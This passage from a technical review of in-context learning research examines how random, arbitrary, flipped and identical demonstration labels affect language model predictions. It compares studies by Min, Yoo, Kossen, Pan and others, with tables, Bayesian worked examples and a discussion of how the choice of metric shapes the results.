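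Random labels lowered accuracy as well as probabilities. On SST-2, the three LLaMA-2 models lost between 20 and 35 points of accuracy, and the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model lost 47. Accuracy alone would have given a different impression for some Falcon models, as Falcon 7B lost only 7 points there. Its log likelihood with random labels sometimes improved as the prompt grew, which Kossen and colleagues attributed to the model recognising the task, but it stayed well below the level reached with gold labels.

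With 500 repetitions, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. For LLaMA-2 70B on MRPC, the difference was only 0.04. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the predictions depend on the labels, but readers need the table to see how much.

### Telling two people's messages apart

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn something new. This required a task whose answers could not have been in any model's training data, so they took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, and asked models to identify the author of each.

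They discarded 42 messages that were web links, article summaries, notices of missed calls or meeting notes. That left 58 by one author and 51 by the other, so always guessing the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. They truncated the messages at 200 characters and shuffled them. The median length was 68 characters, and many messages were plain, such as a proposal to meet at 10:30 on Tuesday.

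A model may well have learned in training that people have different writing styles, and perhaps what kinds of difference to look for. But it can't have learned how these two people write, because their messages were private. However well it recognised the task, it couldn't match the names to the styles without the labels. Any success must therefore come from the pairing of messages and authors in the prompt. The researchers kept the dataset private, partly because future models could be trained on it if it were published, which would ruin the test.

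All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and their accuracy and log likelihood improved as they saw more messages. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Of all the models tested, only Falcon 7B Instruct failed to beat guessing. The result shows that models can learn a new relation, but it is little evidence of how hard a relation they can learn, because it comes from a single task with 109 messages and two writers.

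### Why the earlier study saw so little

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues concluded that random labels barely hurt:

- They did not measure probabilities, which react more strongly to random labels than accuracy does.
- They fixed the number of demonstrations at 16, and the effect of random labels grows with longer prompts.
- Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
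- On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, where labels can have little effect.

Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, k, but their results do little to answer the point about prompt length, because MetaICL was the only model they tested on classification tasks.

Yoo and colleagues' results suggest that this list is incomplete. They found large losses using plain accuracy, 16 demonstrations and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that Min and colleagues had also tested. The use of probabilities, long prompts or large models therefore can't explain those losses. The direct method, the choice of datasets and changes in label frequency probably account for much of the difference. Both replies agree about tasks on which the models are close to guessing.

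### What the replies refute and what they leave standing

Yoo and colleagues refute the general claim that wrong labels barely hurt performance. Their results also show that badly labelled demonstrations can be worse than none. They don't refute the averages that Min and colleagues measured with the channel method and macro-F1. Their finding that the channel method lowers sensitivity to labels makes those averages easier to believe. They did not test multiple-choice tasks, where Min and colleagues found the smallest losses. In their limitations section, they accept the earlier finding that other components of a demonstration, such as the kind of input, have an even stronger effect than the pairing of inputs with labels.

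Kossen and colleagues refute a different claim, that models do not use the pairing at all. Min and colleagues came close to saying this in their introduction, and readers would most easily remember it from the paper. But the paper's measurements never supported it. The average losses were small but not zero, and a model that ignored the pairing would have lost nothing beyond chance variation. A small average loss is compatible with a clear dependence on labels. The disagreement about the data is over how large the loss is and under which conditions.

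Some later experiments still show little loss of accuracy when demonstrations have wrong labels. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks the most useful demonstrations for a prompt. With a DeepSeek model of 7 billion weights, accuracy on SST-2 was about 89.5% whether the chosen examples had correct labels, labels predicted by a model or randomly shuffled labels. On another dataset, CR, accuracy was about 74% in all three cases. Task location explains such results well, and neither reply rules it out for tasks that a model already knows. Kossen and colleagues also think it plausible that labels matter less in question answering, where the answer to one question may be of little help in answering the next.

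The message experiment is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper's suggestion that models don't learn new tasks in the strict sense, since LLaMA-2 learned one from the Slack messages. Sewon Min, that paper's lead author, defines learning more narrowly in an interview quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. Min argues that if learning means gaining a new ability, it requires a change to the weights, and whatever happens in the prompt is a consequence of earlier training. By that definition, no prompt could teach a model anything, and the Slack result would only show that LLaMA-2 already had a general ability to tell writers apart. It still needed correct labels to apply that ability to these two people.

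## The view that models both recognise old tasks and learn new ones

Labels could matter little when a model already knows the task and a great deal when the task is new to it. Building on this idea, Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition, in which a model uses demonstrations only to identify a familiar task and then applies its prior, from task learning, in which it learns a new relation between inputs and labels. A model given gold labels can do both at once, so a good score with them doesn't show how the model reached it.

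### A condition for pure recognition

Pan and colleagues use an equation to define what it means for a model to do nothing but recognise tasks. If x is the test input, y a candidate label and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the demonstrations, then

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The prediction on the left depends on the demonstrations as input-label pairs, while the one on the right depends on the inputs and the labels but not on which label belongs to which input.

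A prompt might contain three film reviews labelled "positive", "negative" and "positive". Relabelling them "negative", "positive" and "positive" changes only which review has which label, so a model that ignores this pairing must give a fourth review exactly the same probabilities as before. Flipping all three labels also changes the number of negatives from one to two, and even a model that ignores the pairing could react to that.

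Yoo and colleagues nearly tested this condition by shuffling the correct labels within each prompt. Both of their models lost accuracy, so neither was only recognising a task it already knew.

### Separating the two abilities

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition, since randomly paired inputs and labels contain no relation to learn. They used arbitrary labels to measure learning, since any accuracy above guessing then has to come from the pairing. The arbitrary-label prompts also left out wording that could identify the task. They contained only the sentence, its symbol and at most a neutral word such as "Label:", while the gold and random prompts contained phrases such as "The sentiment is positive".

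The bias linking "0" with "negative" could still have distorted the results. A model could ignore the demonstrations and answer "0" for every unfavourable review and "1" for every favourable one. It would score 100% if "0" stood for "negative" and 0% if "0" stood for "positive". The researchers drew a new assignment for every prompt, so such a model would average 50%, the same as guessing.

They tested 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. The models were four sizes of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), four of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and six of OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt held 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations in total, and every test input got its own random set. To save money, they used 150 test inputs per dataset for GPT-3 and up to 1,350 for the other families.

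### One flat curve and one that climbs

With random labels, average accuracy hardly changed as models got larger or prompts got longer. The smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model scored about 5 points above.

With arbitrary labels, small models did worse than with random ones and gained little from extra demonstrations, while large models gained a lot. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with arbitrary labels than with random ones, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their gold-label averages. LLaMA 65B also improved but still did worse than with gold labels. Performance improved faster with added demonstrations on sentiment than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

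The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four of the datasets, in percent, with 8 and then 32 demonstrations.

| Dataset | Random | Arbitrary | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 56 → 57 | 55 → 64 | 59 → 66 |
| Stance on atheism | 34 → 29 | 33 → 51 | 33 → 37 |
| Stance on feminism | 40 → 28 | 40 → 49 | 38 → 37 |
| Sentence relations (SICK) | 40 → 43 | 39 → 52 | 44 → 49 |

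Given these trends, both earlier positions are right within a certain range of model sizes and prompt lengths. Min and colleagues mostly tested smaller models with 16 demonstrations. In that setting, models rely mainly on recognising the task, so random labels hurt performance only slightly. Larger models with longer prompts also learn from how inputs are paired with labels, so their performance drops more when the pairing is wrong, as Kossen and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues reported similar results at about the same time.

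But model size and prompt length can't explain the large losses that Yoo and colleagues found with GPT-J. The random-label curve also isn't always flat. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that shuffled labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that also take images, to below zero-shot, and that the larger models fell further. The arbitrary-label curve doesn't always reach the gold-label curve either. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, arbitrary labels came to match the original ones in one setting as examples were added, but stayed well behind in another.

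### Learning, or a more advanced kind of recognition?

Pan and colleagues concede that they don't know how a model learns an arbitrary labelling. It might match the pattern in the demonstrations to concepts from its training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. Three later studies address this question.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, compared changing the labels with changing the inputs. When they replaced the labels by a fixed rule, LLaMA-2 70B started near guessing but passed 80% macro-F1 as demonstrations accumulated. When they kept the labels and rewrote the inputs by a fixed rule, the model never got clearly above guessing, even with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. The altered examples contained something to learn, because a simple word-counting classifier reached about 50% on them, against 41%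 for guessing. A general ability to learn from examples should have worked in both cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the model combines steps it already knows, judging the sentiment of a review and then renaming the answer, though the combination itself may be new.

A model could also score well with arbitrary labels by finding the demonstration most like the test input and copying its label, as Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024). They trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks and found that these could handle unseen labels if they had met enough different labels in training and the underlying rule was of a familiar type. Models trained on linear rules failed on quadratic ones even when the right label was in the prompt. The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B on a rule that used a random matrix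 to sort words into ten classes. It scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, but did much better when the same word had already appeared with its label. The matrix rule is far stranger than anything a user would ask for, so this failure shows only that the ability to learn new tasks has limits.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, object that arbitrary labels leave the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise the task from them. They instead disguised the inputs by replacing some of the words. In one version, each replaced word always had the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" throughout. In the other, each occurrence got a new random replacement, which made the text impossible to decode. They measured learning by the difference in accuracy between the two versions. With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon reviews with the consistent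 cipher and 64.7% with the inconsistent one. The consistent cipher gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.5 points. This is evidence of some learning even when the inputs are hard to recognise. But the difference was no larger for the 70-billion-weight Llama than for the 8-billion one, so on this measure learning did not grow with scale.

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests studying how a model's ability to learn a task depends on the task's relation to those in its training. This is more informative than sorting tasks into old and new, because a task can differ from familiar ones slightly, as when "positive" is renamed "foo", or very greatly, as when the task involves a random matrix.

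### Do the two parts add up to the gold result?

If random labels measured recognition and arbitrary labels measured learning, their gains over guessing should add up to the gain from gold labels. On the tweets in the table, which have two possible labels, GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations scored 7 points above guessing with random labels and 14 above with arbitrary labels. Those gains total 21 points, but the gain with gold labels was only 16. On the other three datasets, arbitrary labels alone beat gold ones. With 150 test inputs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 3-point difference on SICK may be chance, but the differences of 12 and 14 points are less likely to be. The prompts were also worded differently, so the natural phrasing or the real label words may have held the model back.

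Random labels are an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model may still try to learn from the random pairs. If it does, it will pick up noise, and its score will understate how well it recognises the task. This may be why GPT-J did worse on SST-2 with random labels than with no demonstrations. If larger models are also more easily misled by noise, recognition could improve with model size even though scores with random labels stay flat.

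Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, split the result another way. They measure a margin, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Each prompt has 12 demonstrations labelled with meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Each also has a twin in which the two words are swapped throughout, so the correct label is the one that follows the swapped rule. Half the sum of the two margins measures how much the model follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how much it follows the meaning of the words. The table gives average margins for four sizes of Qwen3 base models.

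| Weights | Gold words | Swapped words | Follows demonstrations | Follows meaning | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

The two parts add up to the gold margin by definition, so their sum is not evidence that recognition and learning are additive. The arbitrary-label margin is smaller than the part that follows the demonstrations at every model size, though the two would be equal if arbitrary labels gave a clean measure of learning. For the largest model, the arbitrary-label margin and the part that follows meaning add up to 5.28, well below the gold margin of 6.74. The corresponding sum is too large in Pan and colleagues' accuracies, so neither set of results supports simple addition.

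The part that follows meaning also more than doubles as the models grow. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition doesn't improve with scale, although Pan and colleagues measured only accuracy, not confidence.

### Competition during training

Two abilities that share one set of weights might also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested saved versions of models from successive stages of training, using random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary labels to measure learning. They counted two stages as showing competition if one score rose by more than one point while the other fell by more than one point. This happened in 6 of 16 comparisons each for Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, and in 9 of 16 for MiniCPM 2B.

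These figures are weak evidence of competition. Two scores that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, and the paper doesn't report this baseline. The figures also depend on how many stages the researchers compared. For Pythia 6.9B, the rate was 12.5% with 8 stages and 53% with 32.

The researchers also measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with gold labels (correlation −0.59). The study covers 11 models, and even if the calculation included all of them, a correlation of that size would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. Model size could also explain the correlation, because larger models generally showed less intense competition.

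Their most practical result came from combining the two abilities. They averaged the predictions of two versions of Pythia 1B, the one that was best with random labels and the one that was best with arbitrary labels, giving more weight to the better one. This raised accuracy from 44.6% to 56.3%, above the 51.7% of Pythia 12B. But averaging two versions picked at random already gave 52.7%, so most of the improvement came from combining two predictions rather than from choosing the best version for each ability. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) investigates whether the two abilities have separate locations inside a model, looking at attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another.

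### Similar examples as a second dimension

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the split between recognising old tasks and learning new ones with a coordinate system. One axis is whether the model recognises the task, and the other is whether the demonstrations include an example similar to the test input.

To measure recognition, they took the model's internal state at the position of a demonstration's label and converted it, at each layer, into a ranking of words. After "Germany" and "Berlin", for example, they checked how high "capital" ranked. Their measure is 1 divided by the word's best rank at any layer, so it is 1 if "capital" ranks first at any layer and close to 0 if it never ranks high. It was 1 for capital cities, colours of objects and SST-2, and close to 0 for TREC and a dataset of emotions. They then tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion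 weights.

| | No similar example | Similar example present |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | The model relies on its prior, and random labels change little. | A correct label usually helps. A wrong one lowers accuracy, and smaller models are more likely to copy it. |
| Task not recognised | The model fails and tends to repeat the first demonstration's label. | The model copies the similar example's label, right or wrong, and larger models do so more often. |

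The lower left cell is a useful addition because it covers models that neither recognise the task nor learn it. Liu describes a comparable case in which the demonstrations used a mixture of five nonsense words as labels. The models adopted these labels without any rule for using them, putting 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the ordinary answer, "dog".

The evidence for the coordinate system is limited in places. Zhao and colleagues used a single prompt in a single model, Llama-2 7B, to decide whether models recognise a dataset's task. For SST-2, the word "sentiment" didn't stand out, so they accepted "positive" at the position of the label "negative" instead. Their similar example was the test input itself. They also argue that extra demonstrations help on unrecognised tasks because they are more likely to include a similar example. On one set of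 news stories with eight labels, Llama-2 13B's accuracy rose from 2% with one demonstration to 84% with 12. But one demonstration shows only one of the eight labels, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable word in the model's vocabulary. Much of the rise could therefore come from learning the label space.

The SST-2 results are also a problem for the upper left cell. Zhao and colleagues found that, with six demonstrations, random labels made little difference on average across their three recognised tasks. But on SST-2 alone, random labels lowered performance for GPT-J in Yoo and colleagues' experiments and for the LLaMA-2 models in Kossen and colleagues'. Neither group selected similar examples, and few tasks are likely to be more familiar to a language model than sentiment, so recognising a task does not by itself protect a model from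 wrong labels.

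## Random, flipped and identical labels as different tests

Random, flipped and identical labels give a model different evidence about the task. With two possible answers, random labels on average neither support nor contradict the model's prior, flipped labels contradict it every time, and identical labels show only one of the answers. Studies that use different kinds of labels can therefore find effects of very different sizes, even with the same model and task.

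A few studies compare these changes directly. *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases* (2021) used prompts with 32 demonstrations to detect intentional insults, and flipped labels lowered performance the most. Random labels lowered AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes, by a relative average of 16%. But the study randomised the labels in only half of the demonstrations, so about three quarters of all the labels were probably still correct.

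*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that, for models with around a billion weights, adding demonstrations lowered scores when none or a quarter of the labels were correct. When three quarters were correct, adding more raised scores for most models. Prompts with half of the labels correct gave similar results to prompts with shuffled labels.

### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt. The Stanford AI Lab post applied this idea to random labels. The paper assumes that each training document has a hidden concept running through it, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model has to infer that concept to predict the next word well, and it can do the same with a prompt whose examples share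 a concept.

Evidence builds up by multiplication. Relative to the concept behind the prompt, n examples multiply the weight of a rival concept by roughly

exp(n × r),

where r is the average, over the examples, of the logarithm of P(example | rival) / P(example | prompt's concept). If r is negative, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that with unlimited examples the model's error becomes as low as possible, provided each example separates the concepts by more than the noise that comes from stringing unrelated examples together. They also trained small models on artificial text with this structure, and the models learned to use demonstrations.

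The proof assumes that the prompt's examples come from a concept the model was trained on. Random labels break that assumption, so extending the account to them is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove that it applies.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They extend the earlier calculation about ordinary and reversed sentiment to a prompt of film reviews. The model again expects 10% of labels to be mistakes, so each correct label multiplies the odds of the usual mapping over the flipped one by 9, and each wrong label divides them by 9. If the odds before the prompt are 99 to 1 in favour of the usual mapping, then after c correct and w wrong labels they are

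99 × 9^(c − w).

If eight of the 16 labels are correct and eight are wrong, they cancel out and the odds stay at 99 to 1 against the flipped mapping. If all 16 are wrong, the odds become about 2 × 10¹³ to 1 in favour of it. Nine wrong labels out of 16 are not quite enough to reverse the odds, but ten are. If each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, 23% of random draws contain ten or more wrong labels.

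Suppose also that the model judges the reviews themselves perfectly. It then scores 100% with 77% of the random draws and 0% with the other 23%, for an average of 77%. The average alone would suggest a moderate loss, although no single prompt produced one. With only five draws, there is a 28% chance that none of them reverses the odds, and with three draws a 46% chance. The labels would then appear not to matter. A design that always uses exactly eight correct and eight wrong labels would never reveal these reversals.

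A sensible reader of a prompt full of contradictions would also consider a third hypothesis, that the labels are noise and each has a probability of one half regardless of the review. The table gives the probability of the correct label for the next review, first with two hypotheses and then with the noise hypothesis added at the same starting weight as the flipped mapping.

| Correct / wrong labels | Odds, usual to flipped | P(correct), two hypotheses | P(correct), with noise |
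|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 / 6 | 650,000 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 8 / 8 | 99 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 7 / 9 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 6 / 10 | 1 to 66 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 0 / 16 | 1 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With eight correct and eight wrong labels, the prompt is about 3,500 times more likely under noise than under the usual mapping, which more than offsets noise's low starting weight. The model still picks the correct label, but with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.89. Noise favours neither label, so adding it lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. This would explain why Kossen and colleagues found higher entropy with random labels. Flipped labels should instead make the model confident and wrong, as in the last row.

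### Where real models depart from the example

GPT-J doesn't behave like this on SST-2. With 16 wrong labels, its accuracy was close to 50%, so it followed neither its prior nor the flipped rule. It probably gave every review the same label, because the appendix to *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports a macro-F1 of 33.7%, almost exactly what a model would get by doing that on a balanced two-label dataset.

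Its results with random labels don't fit the example either. The standard deviation in accuracy over five draws was only 4.6 points, and it would have been much larger if some draws had left the prior intact and others had reversed it. GPT-NeoX kept more of its prior on the same reviews, scoring 84.9% with random labels and 70.7% with all labels wrong.

The example unrealistically assumes that every label carries the same weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same odds but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations N, in proportion to N^(1 − α). They fitted this model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five tasks whose demonstrations teach a personality or outlook, such as narcissism. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's probabilities on held-out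 data. They also applied it to sentiment labels that followed a changed rule. If α were 0.5, 16 flipped labels would count as four, which would still multiply the odds of the flipped mapping by 9⁴ = 6,561, enough to overcome a prior of 99 to 1 against it.

The example also treats the possible rules as fixed. In the mathematical model in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024), demonstrations change the weights of known groups of tasks but also gradually shift the tasks themselves. A few wrongly labelled examples can then improve accuracy by helping the model identify the right task, while a larger number lowers it by making the model fit the wrong labels. Lin and Lee observed this rise and fall in accuracy in several language models, including GPT-4.

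*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) raises a more basic objection. If a Bayesian learner generates further data from its own predictions, those predictions should not drift on average, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter. The language models in the study met this condition over short runs but violated it over longer ones in some settings. The odds are therefore a good guide to the evidence in a set of labels, but they predict much less reliably what a particular model will do with it.

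### When new labels change the label frequencies

Changing the labels in a prompt can also change how common each label is, as with the unbalanced hate speech datasets, and that alone may change the answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that GPT-3 tends to answer with labels that are common in its prompt or appear near the end. In one case, three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, and GPT-3 answered "negative" almost 90% of the time.

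If researchers choose random labels with equal probability for an unbalanced dataset, any drop in performance combines the effects of wrongly paired inputs and labels and of a more balanced mix of labels in the demonstrations.

The white supremacist forum posts, the dataset with the highest label sensitivity, show how large the effect of label frequencies can be. The table gives GPT-NeoX's results in percent.

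| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 47.2 |
| Gold labels | 85.0 | 47.3 |
| Shuffled labels | 89.5 | 47.2 |
| Random labels | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| All labels wrong | 13.2 | 12.6 |

A model that called every post harmless would get 89.5% accuracy and 47.2% macro-F1, which are exactly the zero-shot figures. GPT-NeoX apparently also called every post harmless when the labels were shuffled. Gold labels didn't improve on these scores, so the fall to 13.2% can't have come from losing something the model had learned from correct pairings. Most likely, it began repeating "hateful" instead of "harmless".

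Min and colleagues partly controlled for label frequencies by drawing random labels in proportion to how common they were in the training data. With the channel method, this reduced the average loss in classification performance from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J. Label frequencies do not explain the whole reduction, because drawing labels this way, like shuffling them, also leaves more of them correct.

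Balancing the demonstrations before making labels wrong gives a cleaner test, as Yoo and colleagues did on the unbalanced hate speech datasets. Flipping every label in a balanced two-label prompt leaves the label frequencies unchanged, so frequencies alone can't explain the sensitivity to labels that remained after balancing.

Identical labels are the most extreme form of label imbalance. Moderate imbalance may do little harm in later models. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models with eight demonstrations and found that imbalance had only minor effects on most tasks unless it was extreme.

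### What identical labels show

Liu tested identical labels in 2026, mainly on a task where the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". In the main condition, all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and the test descriptions were all of dogs. Control prompts had balanced labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported spread for the controls.

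| Model | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 53 ± 27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 56 ± 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 51 ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 60 ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70 ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 86 ± 7 |

These scores cover only the class missing from the demonstrations. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, or 50% on an equal mixture. Liu chose this measure because an average over both classes would hide the effect. Demonstrations labelled only "dog" caused the same collapse on descriptions of cats. A score of 0% here means that the model always gave the same answer, whereas 0% with flipped labels would mean that it had reversed the rule.

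Several of the control scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B scored at least 90% with no demonstrations, so even balanced examples lowered their accuracy on this task. Their fall to 0% is a change from erratic answers to constant ones. The effect also appears when the controls score well. On three other tasks (sentiment, temperature and size), the gap between balanced and identical labels was 84 to 100 points for these two models and Qwen3-8B, so the balanced prompts must have scored at least 84%.

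Models can also give mostly one answer when the labels are balanced. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights on prompts with alternating labels. With eight demonstrations labelled "positive" or "negative", Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "positive" for 91% of test sentences, and its accuracy was near 50%. They found such collapses for 13 of the 18 pairs of label words that they could score for this model. Across all five models, about three quarters of the collapses were towards the word that the model already favoured without demonstrations. Collapse therefore doesn't require identical labels, though identical labels make it far more predictable and determine its direction.

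Two further results suggest that constant answers partly reflect a shift towards one label. Guo and Yuan subtracted the model's average preference between the two labels in each collapsed condition. This restored accuracy in 36 of 45 conditions, so the model had still distinguished the inputs in most cases. Liu instead corrected for the model's preference when the input has no content, which raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on dogs from 0% to 60%. That is about as good as the control, since balanced prompts scored 56%, although Liu describes the missing 40 points as fixation that survives the correction.

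The position of the labels also matters. In one of Liu's tests, a single correct demonstration of the missing class raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. Counting the wrong labels would not distinguish these two prompts.

When Liu extended the task to four animals, accuracy was 78 to 92% with balanced labels, 45 to 73% with random labels and 0% with identical labels. Random labels lowered accuracy less than identical ones in this task, but their effect still seems too large to call negligible. With four options, three quarters of random labels are wrong on average.

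### Do nonsense labels contradict the Bayesian account?

Liu accepts that identical labels fit the Bayesian account, since they are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes. In the worked example, suppose that four of eight inputs describe dogs and all eight labels are "cat". The label "cat" on a dog is nine times as likely under the rule "always answer cat" as under the usual mapping, so the four mislabelled dogs together favour the constant rule by 6,561 to 1.

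In the disputed case, the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, and the models gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2%. Liu argues that these labels do not match any coherent concept, so a Bayesian model should learn nothing from them and go back to sensible answers such as "dog". Since the models did not do this, Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of permitted answers.

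However, the nonsense labels do show that short arbitrary words follow the colon in this prompt, even though they don't show how to tell a dog from a cat. Suppose the model compares two hypotheses, again with invented numbers. Under the first, the labels are words that suit the description, and any particular nonsense word has a probability of one in a million. Under the second, the labels come from a small set of arbitrary words. A new word is just as improbable as under the first hypothesis, but a word that has already appeared has a probability of one in ten. Eight demonstrations with five different words contain three repeats, which alone favour the second hypothesis by 10¹⁵ to 1. A Bayesian model would then give most of the probability to arbitrary words and almost none to "dog". Xie and colleagues require only that such a concept be among those learned in training, and text full of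 tables and codes could plausibly teach it.

The figure for "dog" should also be compared with a baseline without demonstrations. In the four-animal experiment, three models given no demonstrations assigned the correct animal a probability of at most 0.2%, because many other words can follow a description and a colon. They still ranked it above the other three animals in 80 to 95% of cases. If the baseline is similar in the two-animal task, the nonsense labels hardly reduced the probability of "dog".

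Leaving a label out of the demonstrations makes it less likely, but familiar words can still come from the model's prior, so the idea of a complete list of permitted answers doesn't fit the results well either. With nonsense labels, 33 to 58% of the probability went to words outside the demonstrated set. When the demonstrations in the four-animal task used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still classified 44% and 46% of dogs correctly. Only Pythia-1B fell to 1%.

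Liu argues separately from the models' internal layers, where the correct answer appears before later layers override it. The behavioural results alone don't refute the Bayesian account, but they don't confirm it either, because anyone who can add hypotheses after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern of answers. A fair test would fix the hypotheses and their prior odds in advance, then predict the results for labels the model has not yet seen.

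## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Two studies can report different effects from identical predictions if they score them differently. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy on ethos-race by 23 points but its macro-F1 by only 0.3. With gold labels, GPT-J apparently gave every comment the more common label, so it missed all the rarer cases and its macro-F1 was held to 43.9%. With random labels, it used the other label more often, which lowered accuracy but caught some of the rarer cases.

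On the four unbalanced hate speech datasets, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points and its macro-F1 by 4.3. On SST-2, macro-F1 fell more than accuracy (49 points against 37), because a model that gives every review the same label still gets half of them right. Over all 17 datasets, the average losses were 17.7 points of accuracy and 12.6 of macro-F1. Min and colleagues reported an average loss of 2.6 points of macro-F1 in classification, so the choice of measure explains part of the difference between the two studies, but not most of it.

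### What an average hides

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on seven of the 17 datasets when random labels replaced gold ones.

| Dataset | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| SST-2 | 36.7 | 3.3 |
| ethos-religion | 29.0 | 47.2 |
| MRPC | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| SICK | 9.9 | 18.3 |
| MQP | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| WNLI | 0.3 | −7.0 |
| Mean of all 17 | 17.7 | 15.7 |

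The two means are similar, but the models behave very differently on SST-2 and ethos-religion. On WNLI, GPT-NeoX did 7 points better with random labels. That may be chance, since the test set has only 71 items, but this gain still offsets a loss on another dataset. The mean gives those 71 items the same weight as the 2,141 forum posts. Min and colleagues' average similarly obscures GPT-J's large loss on the financial news sentences.

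Averaging over the answers within a dataset can hide just as much. For this reason, Liu scored only the class missing from the demonstrations. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give an example that doesn't involve labels in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They asked each test question 20 times on its own and 20 times with 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words in front of it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the added text lowered Mistral Large 3's average accuracy by only 3 points. But on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by 53 points. That alone would lower the average by about 5 points, so gains on other questions must have offset part of the drop.

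Absolute changes in opposite directions can't cancel, so random variation between repeated answers looks like an effect even when the added text does nothing. Zhang and colleagues estimated this variation by comparing random samples of the answers given without the text, then subtracted it. A label experiment that samples its answers needs the same correction.

### The same loss against two baselines

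A loss of five points might be most of what the demonstrations contributed or only a small part of it. To express this, Yoo and colleagues defined the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER:

GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot),

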